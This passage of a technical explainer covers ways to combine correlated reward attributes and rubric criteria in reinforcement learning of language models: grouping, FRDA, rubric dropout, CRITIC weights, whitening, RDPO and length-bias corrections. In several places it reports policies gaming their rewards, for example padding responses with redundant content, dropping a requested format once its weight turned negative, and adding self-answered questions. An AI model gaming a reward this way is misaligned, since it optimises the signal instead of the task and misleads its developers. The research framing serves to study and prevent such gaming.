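A developer who merges correlated attributes also has to reduce their combined weight, as with exact duplicates. For example, replacing the helpfulness and correctness terms in NVIDIA's goodness score with their average, at the same combined weight of 1.45, would leave the reward almost unchanged.

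For written criteria, merging means rewriting several as one. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list the qualities on which preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback differ, which produced 3,151 candidate criteria. It then repeatedly clustered similar candidates, split each cluster into groups of criteria that measure the same thing, and rewrote each group as a single criterion, which left 711. Of these, it kept the 40 that each summarised at least ten candidates, then chose 20 of those to balance frequency and variety.

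The cut from 711 to 40 criteria removed rare ones, whether or not they overlapped with others. For example, a criterion about wrong doses that came up in only three pairs of responses would be dropped. A developer who wants to merge duplicates without losing rare faults should therefore review the infrequent criteria by hand.

Roy and colleagues also check the effective dimensionality of the finished set, which indicates how many distinct qualities the criteria capture. This is sensible because differently worded criteria can still produce nearly the same scores.

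### Grouping attributes and weighting the groups

Grouping suits attributes that overlap but aren't close enough to merge. The developer sorts them into groups, averages within each group, and then gives each group a weight $W_g$:

$$S=\sum_g W_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}a_i$$

where $n_g$ is the number of attributes in group $g$. Adding another attribute to a group no longer increases the group's total weight.

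The group averages can have very different spreads, though. In the earlier example with three overlapping quality attributes and an unrelated safety attribute, safety accounted for 13% of the variance of the plain sum. Averaging the three quality attributes and giving the two groups equal weight raises its share to 57%, because averaging cancels some of the variation in the quality scores. To make the shares equal at 50%, the developer has to standardise the group averages before adding them.

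Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, studied what happens to a rubric reward without such groups. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 6,400 chat prompts, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A judge marked every criterion as satisfied or not, and the reward was the weighted share satisfied. To see what changed inside this total, they had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. If $r_d$ is the score on dimension $d$ and $W_d$ is the total weight of its criteria, the reward equals

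$$r=\sum_d\frac{W_d}{\sum_{d'}W_{d'}}\,r_d$$

A dimension's weight therefore depends partly on how many criteria the rubric happens to contain for it.

During training, the total reward kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight within communication style, declined steadily. The policy had learned to list irrelevant or redundant content that satisfied more criteria. Its win rate on Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer version of the benchmark of difficult user queries, rose at first and then fell. Xia and colleagues attribute the decline to the rubrics giving much more weight to the dimensions that kept improving than to those that stagnated or fell.

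### Normalising each dimension before averaging

Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), borrows its first step from *GDPO*. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. The method subtracts the group's mean $\mu_d$ from response $i$'s score on each dimension and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_d$:

$$\hat A_{i,d}=\frac{r_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

FRDA then averages these values with equal weights over the dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers. It normalises the average again to get the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces that response.

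Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before normalising the total, which can discard information. Suppose a prompt has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, and one response earns no points. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one point or two, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one point and 1.41 for two. *GDPO* reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy on function calling under GDPO and 30.2% under GRPO, with five training runs for each method.

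The extra credit makes sense if the rewards measure different things. If they are duplicates, a response that meets one requirement gets credit for two. With equal weights on three normalised rewards that have correlations of 0.9 with each other, and on a fourth that is unrelated, the fourth accounts for only 11% of the variance of the sum. FRDA avoids much of this problem because it sorts the criteria by meaning before it normalises. Any overlap between the five dimensions remains, and Xia and colleagues accept that sorting by hand inevitably leaves some. (A second method in their paper uses whitening to add an overall preference score without its overlap.)

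Normalisation doesn't correct for differences in difficulty either. *GDPO* trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for the right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Halving its weight changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by only 0.6 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight fell to a quarter of its original value.

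For FRDA, the next table gives average benchmark scores over the last third of training, when the policy is most likely to exploit flaws in the rubric. The comparison includes random dropout, which leaves out 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step.

| Benchmark | All criteria | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
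| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

FRDA was clearly better than dropout in chat and science but had almost no advantage in medicine. Xia and colleagues point out that the medical rubrics already spread their weight most evenly across dimensions, so there was less to correct. That fits their theory, but three domains are too few to rule out other differences between the domains as the explanation. The total rubric reward rose at nearly the same rate with and without FRDA, so slower training doesn't explain the gains.

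Normalisation was essential. When Xia and colleagues averaged the raw dimension scores with equal weights, the Arena-Hard result fell to 64.8, below the 67.4 for the uncorrected reward. A dimension with a single criterion can only score 0 or 1, while the average of ten criteria usually varies less, so the dimensions with the fewest criteria can dominate an average of raw scores.

Grouping can also hide a conflict within a group. Conciseness fell while the overall communication style score stagnated, so gains in its other attributes must have offset the loss. FRDA still rewards a policy for trading conciseness for those gains. At the end of training, the policy trained with FRDA gave responses 13% shorter than the uncorrected policy's, but their length had grown by 37% over the last 200 steps, compared with 38% without FRDA. A developer who groups attributes should keep recording the scores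 inside each group, and split the group if they move in opposite directions.

Weighting attributes equally is also a choice. If factual reliability matters more than style, it should have a higher weight, which the developer can apply after normalising.

### Leaving out similar criteria together

Random dropout changes the reward during training without permanently removing any criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores all responses to a prompt on the same random subset of its rubric and draws a new subset at the next training step. For example, a policy might learn to open every answer with a tidy list because that satisfies a criterion about organisation. Opening with a list then earns nothing on the steps that leave out that criterion.

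They trained models with a cheap judge and checked the results with a stronger one, on benchmarks that differed from the training data. For their largest model, leaving out half the criteria during training raised the share of criteria the stronger judge considered satisfied from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. These figures are averages over the last third of training. When 60% were left out, the medical result fell to 27.7%, slightly worse than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good response.

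Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If $r$ criteria state the same requirement and each is dropped independently with probability $f$, the requirement is missing from the reward only when all $r$ are dropped, which happens with probability $f^r$. For example, one medical rubric on a childhood elbow injury has three criteria concerning how rare the injury becomes after about age five. With 50% dropout, at least one of them remains in the reward seven times out of eight.

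Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording in advance and drops whole groups, so the requirement again disappears with probability $f$. Yang and colleagues compared it with independent dropout for three model sizes in both domains. The stronger judge's score was higher with block dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The consistency is encouraging, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Of the six comparisons, Yang and colleagues repeated only the one with the largest gain. The two runs with independent dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1%, and the two with blocks scored 25.1% and 25.9%. The gain of 2.8 points is the difference between the later runs of each kind, and averaging both runs reduces it to less than one point.

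Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to redundancy. One block of a rubric for a probability question about rolling a die contains a criterion for identifying the multiples of 5 and another for identifying the odd numbers. A response can get one right and the other wrong.

Dropout, with or without blocks, doesn't correct the weights. Each criterion stays in the reward about equally often, so over many steps a requirement with three copies still counts about three times. A developer who has already sorted the criteria into blocks can fix this by averaging within each block.

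### Lowering the weight of correlated attributes

Grouping requires someone, or some program, to decide which attributes belong together. CRITIC, a rule that Danae Diakoulaki, George Mavrotas and Lefteris Papayannakis published in 1995 for decisions with multiple criteria, avoids this by calculating weights from the scores:

$$C_i=\sigma_i\sum_{j\neq i}(1-\rho_{ij}),\qquad w_i=\frac{C_i}{\sum_j C_j}$$

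An attribute gets a high weight if its scores vary a lot (a large $\sigma_i$) and have low correlations $\rho_{ij}$ with the other attributes.

Suppose helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, safety is uncorrelated with both, and all three have the same standard deviation. Summing $1-\rho$ over the other two attributes gives 0.06 + 1 = 1.06 for helpfulness, the same for correctness, and 2 for safety. Dividing each sum by their total gives weights of 25.7%, 25.7% and 48.5%, close to the 25%, 25% and 50% that grouping would give.

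CRITIC's correction for duplicates weakens as the number of unrelated attributes grows. It lowers the duplicates' weights only for their correlation with each other, and that correlation becomes a smaller part of the sum used to compute each weight. With two exact duplicates and four unrelated attributes, CRITIC gives the pair 29% of the weight and each of the others 18%. Grouping would give the pair and each of the others 20%.

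More seriously, the rule doesn't distinguish useful independent information from noise. If a column of random numbers with the same spread replaced safety in the first example, it would also get 48.5% of the weight. Random rating error lowers correlations, so CRITIC tends to give more weight to attributes on which annotators disagree. A developer should therefore check how reliable each attribute is before using it.

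*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies CRITIC to rubrics. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a judge compares every pair on each of three to five criteria, which gives each response a win rate on each criterion. CRITIC computes weights for the criteria from these win rates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method then blends those weights with importance weights that a language model assigned when it wrote the rubric. The final reward depends on how close a response is to the best win rates in the group and how far it is from the worst, rather than being a weighted sum.

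The trained model averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 with the importance weights alone. Weights from an entropy formula, which ignores correlation, gave 61.5. A third rule, which tends to favour criteria that share variation with the others, gave 62.2. That rule would probably have done much worse if penalising overlap were the main reason for the improvement.

In the worked example that Shen and colleagues give, a request for a love poem, CRITIC hardly changed the result:

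| Criterion | Importance weight | CRITIC weight | Blended weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an original poem | 30.0% | 24.1% | 29.1% |
| Expresses the requested contrast | 30.0% | 29.5% | 29.9% |
| Uses effective poetic craft | 20.0% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
| Keeps a sincere romantic tone | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

No weight changed by more than about one percentage point. The correlations behind the CRITIC weights are also unreliable, because each comes from only eight responses. With so few, two unrelated criteria will often have a sample correlation of 0.4 or more in either direction.

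The study offers little support for using CRITIC in an ordinary weighted sum. When Shen and colleagues used the blended weights that way, the average fell to 59.8, and they report no comparable result for the importance weights alone. The pairwise comparisons also take more compute, using 2 billion tokens for judging during training, compared with 0.07 billion for methods that score each response separately.

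Recalculating weights from the policy's own responses could also encourage reward hacking. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, which raises the weight of criteria on which the current responses differ most. It scored 27.0% in medicine, below the 28.2% for fixed weights, perhaps because the policy was often just learning to exploit those criteria. The factor $\sigma_i$ in CRITIC could have the same effect. Calculating the weights once, from several hundred responses, and then fixing them would avoid this and make the correlation estimates more reliable, but the weights would not adapt if the correlations changed during training.

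## Removing correlation by whitening

CRITIC lowers the weights of correlated attributes but leaves the scores unchanged. Whitening replaces the scores with the same number of uncorrelated scores, each with a variance of 1, and the developer adds these instead of the original ones. Whitening doesn't merge duplicate attributes, and it can turn a positive weight into a negative one.

### The calculation

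The developer first standardises each attribute over a sample of responses, so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For standardised scores this is the same as the correlation matrix. The next step is to take its inverse square root. If $U$ holds the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and $\Lambda$ its eigenvalues,

$$\Sigma^{-1/2}=U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}$$

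Multiplying a response's scores $a$ by this matrix stretches the combinations that vary little and compresses those that vary a lot, until all have the same variance. The developer then adds the new scores with weights $w$:

$$S=w^{\top}\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}a\big)=\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}w\big)^{\top}a$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the original scores. As long as the covariance matrix is fixed, whitening is therefore just a way to set the weights, which a developer can compute as $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$.

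### Three versions of whitening

The inverse square root is one of infinitely many matrices that remove the correlations, because rotating uncorrelated scores with equal variances leaves them uncorrelated. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, compare the common choices by how closely each new score resembles the original.

Symmetric whitening, also called ZCA or Mahalanobis whitening, uses the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Kessy and colleagues prove that, for standardised scores, it maximises the sum of the correlations between each new score and its original. The new correctness score is still mainly about correctness, but part of what it shares with the other attributes has been removed. If the scores are not standardised first, the result depends on the scale of each attribute.

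Principal-component whitening produces combinations of the attributes, ordered by how much of the total variation they capture. If helpfulness and correctness are near-duplicates, one combination is roughly their average and another is their difference. There is then no separate correctness score to which a weight meant for correctness can be applied. The sign of each combination is also arbitrary, so giving the difference a positive weight might reward helpfulness at the expense of correctness or the reverse, depending on the software.

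Cholesky whitening takes the attributes in a chosen order. It leaves the first standardised score unchanged and replaces each later score with whatever a regression on the earlier ones can't explain, rescaled to a variance of 1. The last score thus comes to mean "correctness beyond what the other attributes predict", and a different order gives different scores. (Some software, like the version that Kessy and colleagues describe, works backwards and keeps the last score unchanged.)

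They compared the versions of whitening on four measurements of 150 iris flowers. With symmetric whitening of standardised scores, the correlations between new and original measurements ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. With principal components, the correlations were 0.89, 0.88, 0.05 and 0.08. Cholesky whitening kept one measurement exactly, but another had a correlation of only 0.27.

### Near-duplicates keep two votes

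Suppose helpfulness $h$ and correctness $c$ have a correlation of 0.943, as in HelpSteer2, and safety $s$ is uncorrelated with both. All three are standardised and have a weight of 1. Symmetric whitening gives

$$h'=2.45h-1.74c,\qquad c'=2.45c-1.74h,\qquad s'=s$$

The new helpfulness score correlates at 0.82 with the old one and at 0.58 with the old correctness score. When the developer adds the new scores, the large coefficients mostly cancel, leaving $0.72h+0.72c+s$.

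| Method | Reward | Share of variance from helpfulness and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $h+c+s$ | 80% |
| Symmetric whitening | $0.72h+0.72c+s$ | 67% |
| Merging into one standardised score | $0.51h+0.51c+s$ | 50% |

If helpfulness and correctness are really one quality, a developer who wants it to count as much as safety should merge them. Whitening produces three scores of equal variance, two of which come from the pair. If the three are weighted equally, the pair gets two-thirds of the weight, however close its correlation is to 1.

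The gap widens with more duplicates. With five attributes whose pairwise correlations are all 0.943, and one unrelated attribute, the five account for 96% of the variance of a plain sum, 83% after whitening and 50% after merging. Whitening removes the extra influence due to correlation, but not the influence due to having more scores.

### When a weight turns negative

Cholesky whitening is riskier. With helpfulness first, the new correctness score is

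$$c'=\frac{c-0.943h}{\sqrt{1-0.943^2}}=3.00c-2.83h$$

Adding the unchanged helpfulness score gives $-1.83h+3.00c$. If two responses are equally correct and equally safe, the more helpful one gets the lower reward. Putting correctness first would penalise correctness instead. For any two standardised scores with equal weights, the coefficient on the first is $1-\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is negative whenever the correlation $\rho$ exceeds $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

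A developer could easily miss the negative coefficient on helpfulness. The pair still accounts for 67% of the variance, and the reward still has a correlation of 0.58 with helpfulness on ordinary responses, because more helpful responses are usually more correct too. The problem does show up in the effective weight of helpfulness, which is −61%. One remedy is to give the new correctness score a smaller weight. In this example, any weight up to 0.35 keeps the coefficient on helpfulness from becoming negative.

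Symmetric whitening never reverses either of two equally weighted scores. With unequal weights it can, as Olaleye and colleagues prove. The score with the smaller weight gets a negative coefficient exactly when

$$\rho>\frac{2w_1w_2}{w_1^2+w_2^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.943, whitening gives the attribute with the smaller weight a negative coefficient once the other weight is more than 1.41 times as large. NVIDIA did not whiten its goodness score, but its two sets of weights show how easily a developer could cross that threshold. Leaving coherence aside, the earlier weights of 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.80 for correctness would keep both coefficients positive, while the later weights of 0.30 and 0.74 would give helpfulness a coefficient of −0.55.

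Whitening also makes the choice of weights matter more, so the earlier point that exact weights seldom matter within a correlated group no longer applies. Under a normal approximation, those two sets of weights on helpfulness and correctness would rank about 2% of response pairs differently in a plain sum, but about 9% after whitening.

With three or more attributes, whitening can give an attribute a negative coefficient even when the weights are equal. Suppose overall helpfulness has a correlation of 0.7 with both correctness and coherence, which are uncorrelated with each other. Symmetric whitening with equal weights then gives correctness and coherence coefficients of 2.07 each and helpfulness a coefficient of −1.21. This can occur in a dataset that rates overall quality alongside its components.

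Olaleye and colleagues trained a policy to solve school mathematics problems and found that whitening reversed the sign of one reward's weight. The original weights were 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.3 for presenting it in the requested format. Only correct answers could earn the format reward, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. With these weights, whitening makes the format weight negative when the correlation exceeds 0.55, and the whitened weights were 2.94 and −2.01. Over 500 steps, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, which does not whiten, both reached 0.86.

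The policy could drop the format without losing accuracy because the grader also accepted the last number in a response as the answer. In function-calling experiments, the same method sometimes estimated correlations of 1.000 between the format and length rewards, but training did not collapse, probably because the length reward could hardly vary among acceptable responses. A negative coefficient is most dangerous when the policy can easily lower the attribute it applies to.

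### Inflated noise and outdated covariances

Whitening amplifies the difference between two near-duplicates, which is often the least reliable part of the data. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so whitening multiplies their difference by 4.2, making it account for half the variance of each new score. The reliability check showed that rating error alone might explain this entire difference in HelpSteer2. The difference cancels out if the two scores are added with equal weights, but with weights of 2 and 1, its share of the weighted sum's variance rises from 0.3% before whitening to 10% after.

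The multiplier is also hard to estimate. Olaleye and colleagues used 32 responses per training step. If the responses are independent, a correlation of 0.943 has a standard error of about 0.02. Lowering the correlation by that much gives a multiplier of 3.6, and raising it gives 5.2. Their bound on the squared error of the whitened weights grows with the inverse cube of the smallest eigenvalue. The bound is too loose to give a realistic figure, but it correctly implies that near-duplicates are the hardest case.

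If a rubric has more criteria than there are scored responses, the ordinary covariance estimate cannot be inverted, which whitening requires. Kessy and colleagues recommend using a regularised estimate instead. A common choice, Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, pulls the estimated correlations towards zero. In a function-calling run with two rewards, shrinkage lowered the largest estimated correlation from 0.87 to 0.37 but did not improve the training reward.

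Averaging estimates over many training steps reduces noise, but the average lags behind the policy. This lag prolonged the reversal in the mathematics experiment. By step 50 the policy had largely abandoned the requested format, and the actual correlation had fallen to about 0.41, below the threshold. But each new batch had a weight of only 1% in the running average, so the estimate stayed above the threshold until at least step 58 and whitening kept penalising the format.

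Even without a collapse, whitening helped only during training. With three function-calling rewards, its training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's, and it was ahead in all seven runs, but its accuracy on new prompts was 0.438, compared with 0.446 for GDPO. With four rewards, its accuracy was about 0.03 lower than GDPO's in the two runs that Olaleye and colleagues evaluated. They had also changed how they normalised the rewards, so the training gain may not come from whitening.

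They advise developers to merge near-duplicate attributes or leave them unwhitened, and to whiten a safety reward only if its final weight can't go negative. Setting negative weights to zero is an obvious safeguard, but they did not test it.

### Whitened weights for rubric criteria

Results are better for rubrics, where the criteria are more numerous and no single pair dominates. In February 2026 Meta published recursive rubric decomposition, the procedure described earlier that splits broad criteria and filters out redundant ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* adds a final step that whitens the remaining criteria, and derives it from a bound on how often the rubric picks the worse of two responses:

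$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\left(-\frac{(w^{\top}\mu)^2}{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ lists each criterion's edge, meaning how far its verdicts lean towards the better response, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the criteria's errors. If these covariances differ according to which response is better, the larger error variance applies. With $m$ equally weighted criteria that have the same edge $\mu$, the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and error correlations of $\rho$, the bound becomes

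$$\exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

If the errors are independent, each added criterion helps as much as the last. At an error correlation of 0.5, twenty criteria are equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above two.

The weights that minimise the general bound are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but calculating the edges $\mu$ would require labelled preferences. The paper therefore uses $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf 1$, which is symmetric whitening with equal weights. The derivation assumes that the edges are interchangeable after whitening, not that all criteria are equally informative. In the three-score example, equal edges after whitening mean that helpfulness and correctness each have an original edge 39% larger than safety's. If all three original edges were equal, the bound would favour $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1$, which gives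 helpfulness and correctness together 51% of the variance, almost the same as merging them.

A second gap between the theory and the method is that the bound depends on correlations between errors, but the method estimates correlations between scores. Two accurate criteria will agree because both are right, and whitening reduces their weight for this agreement as well as for shared errors.

The paper tested the weights on 350 difficult response pairs from JudgeBench and about 10,200 pairs with human preferences from PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the better response:

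| Method | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-405B | PPE, Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| New rubric, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| New rubric, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| New rubric, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

GPT-4o gained 17.7 points on JudgeBench, 14.4 from better rubrics and 3.3 from whitening. Whitened weights beat weights from a language model by about three pairs out of 350, too few to mean much alone. But whitened weights also came first in the other three comparisons, and PPE is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the result there.

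Whitening helped most when the search for new criteria ran longest. The search stops after a set number of rejected proposals, normally 15. When the limit was raised to 20, JudgeBench accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights. This fits the theory, since a longer search probably lets in more overlapping criteria. However, accuracy with equal weights also rose and fell irregularly at lower limits.

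Rubric quality mattered far more than the weights. When the sample responses used to develop the rubrics came only from GPT-4o, instead of from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy with whitened weights dropped to 62.3%.

Whitening also helped in training. Policies trained with whitened weights scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than those trained with equal weights, for two models on two benchmarks. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training, 81.3% with equal weights and 82.8% with whitened ones.

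### Whitening in a large training run

The Chinese company Meituan used whitening to train its language model LongCat-Flash. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, call the method RDPO. They measure redundancy among $n$ standardised rewards by

$$\eta_{\text{corr}}=\frac{n}{\sum_{i,j}|\rho_{ij}|}$$

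For two rewards this is $1/(1+|\rho|)$, which falls from 1 for uncorrelated rewards to 0.5 for duplicates. For helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 it would be 0.51. The formula ignores the sign of the correlation, so it treats conflicting rewards, such as correctness and brevity, as redundant, even though each contains information that the other lacks.

RDPO has two parts. The first replaces the usual normalisation with one based mainly on each response's rank among the responses to the same prompt, adjusted for the size of the gaps, so that one extreme reward can't dominate. The second is symmetric whitening with equal weights, using a running covariance estimate after five warm-up steps. Each task has its own rewards, and RDPO whitens only within a task:

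- Mathematics: correctness and length.
- Code: correctness and length.
- Instruction following: a rule-based check and a rubric.
- General writing: length, a preference model and a rubric.

For the three tasks with only two rewards, whitening changes less than it seems to. If the normalised rewards $a_1$ and $a_2$ have equal variances, the whitened sum is

$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

This ranks the responses to a prompt exactly as the plain sum does. Whitening only changes how much the task counts relative to others in the batch, giving less weight to tasks whose rewards agree and more to tasks whose rewards conflict. It changes the balance between the rewards themselves only in general writing, or where the variances differ.

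Bai and colleagues tested each part on a smaller model, with GDPO as the baseline:

| Benchmark | Before training | GDPO | New normalisation only | Whitening only | Both (RDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.64 | 78.56 | 81.70 | 81.33 | 83.55 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.58 | 58.54 | 59.69 | 60.31 | 60.42 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 12.90 | 14.00 | 12.30 | 13.80 | 14.40 |
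| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 30.10 | 24.00 | 27.50 | 25.20 | 21.50 |
| FullStackBench (code) | 55.57 | 55.87 | 56.19 | 56.70 | 56.91 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 82.93 | 83.54 | 85.37 | 84.15 | 85.37 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 77.84 | 77.25 | 77.78 | 77.25 | 78.51 |

Adding whitening to the new normalisation improved five scores, mostly by two points or less, and left HumanEval+ unchanged. The largest change was a six-point drop in creative writing, the benchmark closest to the only task with three rewards. This drop is only tentative evidence against whitening, because the table gives one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs, and whitening alone scored slightly better than GDPO in creative writing.

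The full LongCat-Flash run had a different result, with RDPO beating GRPO on 12 of 14 benchmarks. Creative writing improved from 70.6 before training to 82.5 with ordinary GRPO and 89.0 with RDPO. On hard prompts, the scores were 49.4, 65.8 and 76.1 in the same order. The run shows that whitening can work in large-scale training, but the new normalisation could be responsible for all of the gain over GRPO, because the run had no GDPO baseline and no version without whitening.

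### Adding only what the rubric misses

Cholesky whitening is more useful when the order of the scores is meaningful. In October 2026 Xia and colleagues applied it to a rubric combined with a general preference model, which gives each response one overall score. Each prompt's rubric covered only two to five of the quality dimensions they had defined, and the preference model could fill the gaps. But the model also responds to qualities already in the rubric, so adding its score directly would count them twice.

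Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC) normalises the rubric dimensions and the preference score within each group of responses. It then applies Cholesky whitening with the preference score last, which reduces that score to the part the rubric dimensions can't predict linearly. RSDC rescales this remainder to a variance of 1 and averages it with the whitened rubric dimensions.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each kind of reward and averaged its Arena-Hard v2.0 scores over the last third of training:

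| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.41 |
| Preference model only | 77.08 |
| Sum of rubric and preference scores | 78.12 |
| Preference score added as another normalised dimension, without whitening | 78.13 |
| RSDC | 79.58 |

Most of the improvement over the rubric came from the preference model. Simply adding the rubric gained one point over the preference model alone, and RSDC gained another 1.5. That last gain is consistent with the idea that removing overlap helps, but RSDC also whitens the rubric dimensions against each other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference remainder. The test covers only chat and one policy model, because Xia and colleagues had no ready-made preference models for science or medicine.

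Weights can also become negative here, at lower correlations than with two scores. If $k$ uncorrelated rubric dimensions each have the same correlation with the preference score, their coefficients turn negative once that correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{k+1}$, which is 0.45 for four dimensions. A developer should multiply out the coefficients and reduce the weight of the preference remainder if any rubric dimension's coefficient is negative.

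Whitening can also help with monitoring, where it carries none of these risks because it doesn't affect the reward. For example, Xia and colleagues found the loss of conciseness described earlier after seeing a clear fall in the whitened score for communication style. The whitened score for factual reliability also fell.

The part of a preference score that the rubric dimensions don't explain may reflect a quality the rubric missed, but it also contains the preference model's errors and biases, including any length bias that those dimensions don't predict. Rescaling this part to a variance of 1 can amplify those errors and biases.

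## Removing the influence of response length

Length needs its own correction because it differs from the other attributes. A program can measure it exactly, without rating error. It also affects several attributes at once, since a longer response may score higher on helpfulness, complexity and instruction following. Length is also partly a cause of quality, because an extra paragraph may supply a step that a shorter answer leaves out. But the paragraph may also be padding, and a character count doesn't distinguish the two.

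### Length bias from 2023 to 2026

The best-known early evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that policies gained from the reward models of the time.

Length bias probably starts in the preference data. People often choose the longer of two responses because it is more complete, and a reward model trained only on their choices may learn to reward length itself. If it does, reinforcement learning teaches the policy to write longer responses. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that trained its own language model with GRPO, using only a reward model's score. The policy learned to add its own questions to each response and answer them.

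In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured the Spearman correlation between reward and length for 33 reward models on RewardBench. The mean absolute correlation was 0.29, but some of this could be due to longer responses actually being better.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated length by having GPT-4o write longer versions of answers to 100 user questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each longer version without the added verbosity, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. Reward models and language-model judges preferred the longer answer in about 60% of pairs. Length was one of the two features on which the language-model judges differed most from people.

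Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded version of the correct one, averaging 477 words. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to avoid length bias, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded.

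One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still had a correlation of 0.27 between reward and length on the ordinary responses in RewardBench 2. A developer who saw only that figure would add a length penalty, even though the model already penalises padding too heavily, at least in mathematics.

### ArmoRM's verbosity penalty

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues faced this problem when combining ArmoRM's 19 heads, most of which correlate strongly with verbosity. ArmoRM's weights, which a gating network chooses for each prompt, can't be negative, so no choice of weights on the other heads could cancel a bias they all share. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score $v$ from each attribute before weighting:

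$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i v$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the correlation between the corrected attribute and verbosity zero on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. With Pearson's coefficient, this means setting the covariance to zero:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i-\lambda_i v,\;v)=\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,v)-\lambda_i\,\mathrm{Var}(v)=0$$

Solving for $\lambda_i$ gives

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}=\rho_{iv}\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_v}$$

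If correlation is measured with Pearson's coefficient, the penalty weight $\lambda_i$ that makes an attribute uncorrelated with verbosity is the slope of a regression of the attribute on verbosity. The corrected score is the part of the attribute that verbosity can't predict linearly, as in Cholesky whitening with verbosity first, but without the rescaling that amplifies noise. ArmoRM uses Spearman's coefficient, which has no such formula because subtracting verbosity changes the ranks, so a developer has to search for $\lambda_i$ numerically. The ArmoRM paper reports no results without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution to the model's accuracy is unknown.

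A value of $\lambda$ that works on one dataset can be wrong for another. With the figures that Zhilin Wang and colleagues published for helpfulness and verbosity, $\lambda$ is $0.2555\times0.979/0.929$, or about 0.27, in HelpSteer, and $0.0600\times1.270/0.757$, or about 0.10, in HelpSteer2. Applying each value to both datasets leaves these correlations between corrected helpfulness and verbosity:

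| Penalty | On HelpSteer | On HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
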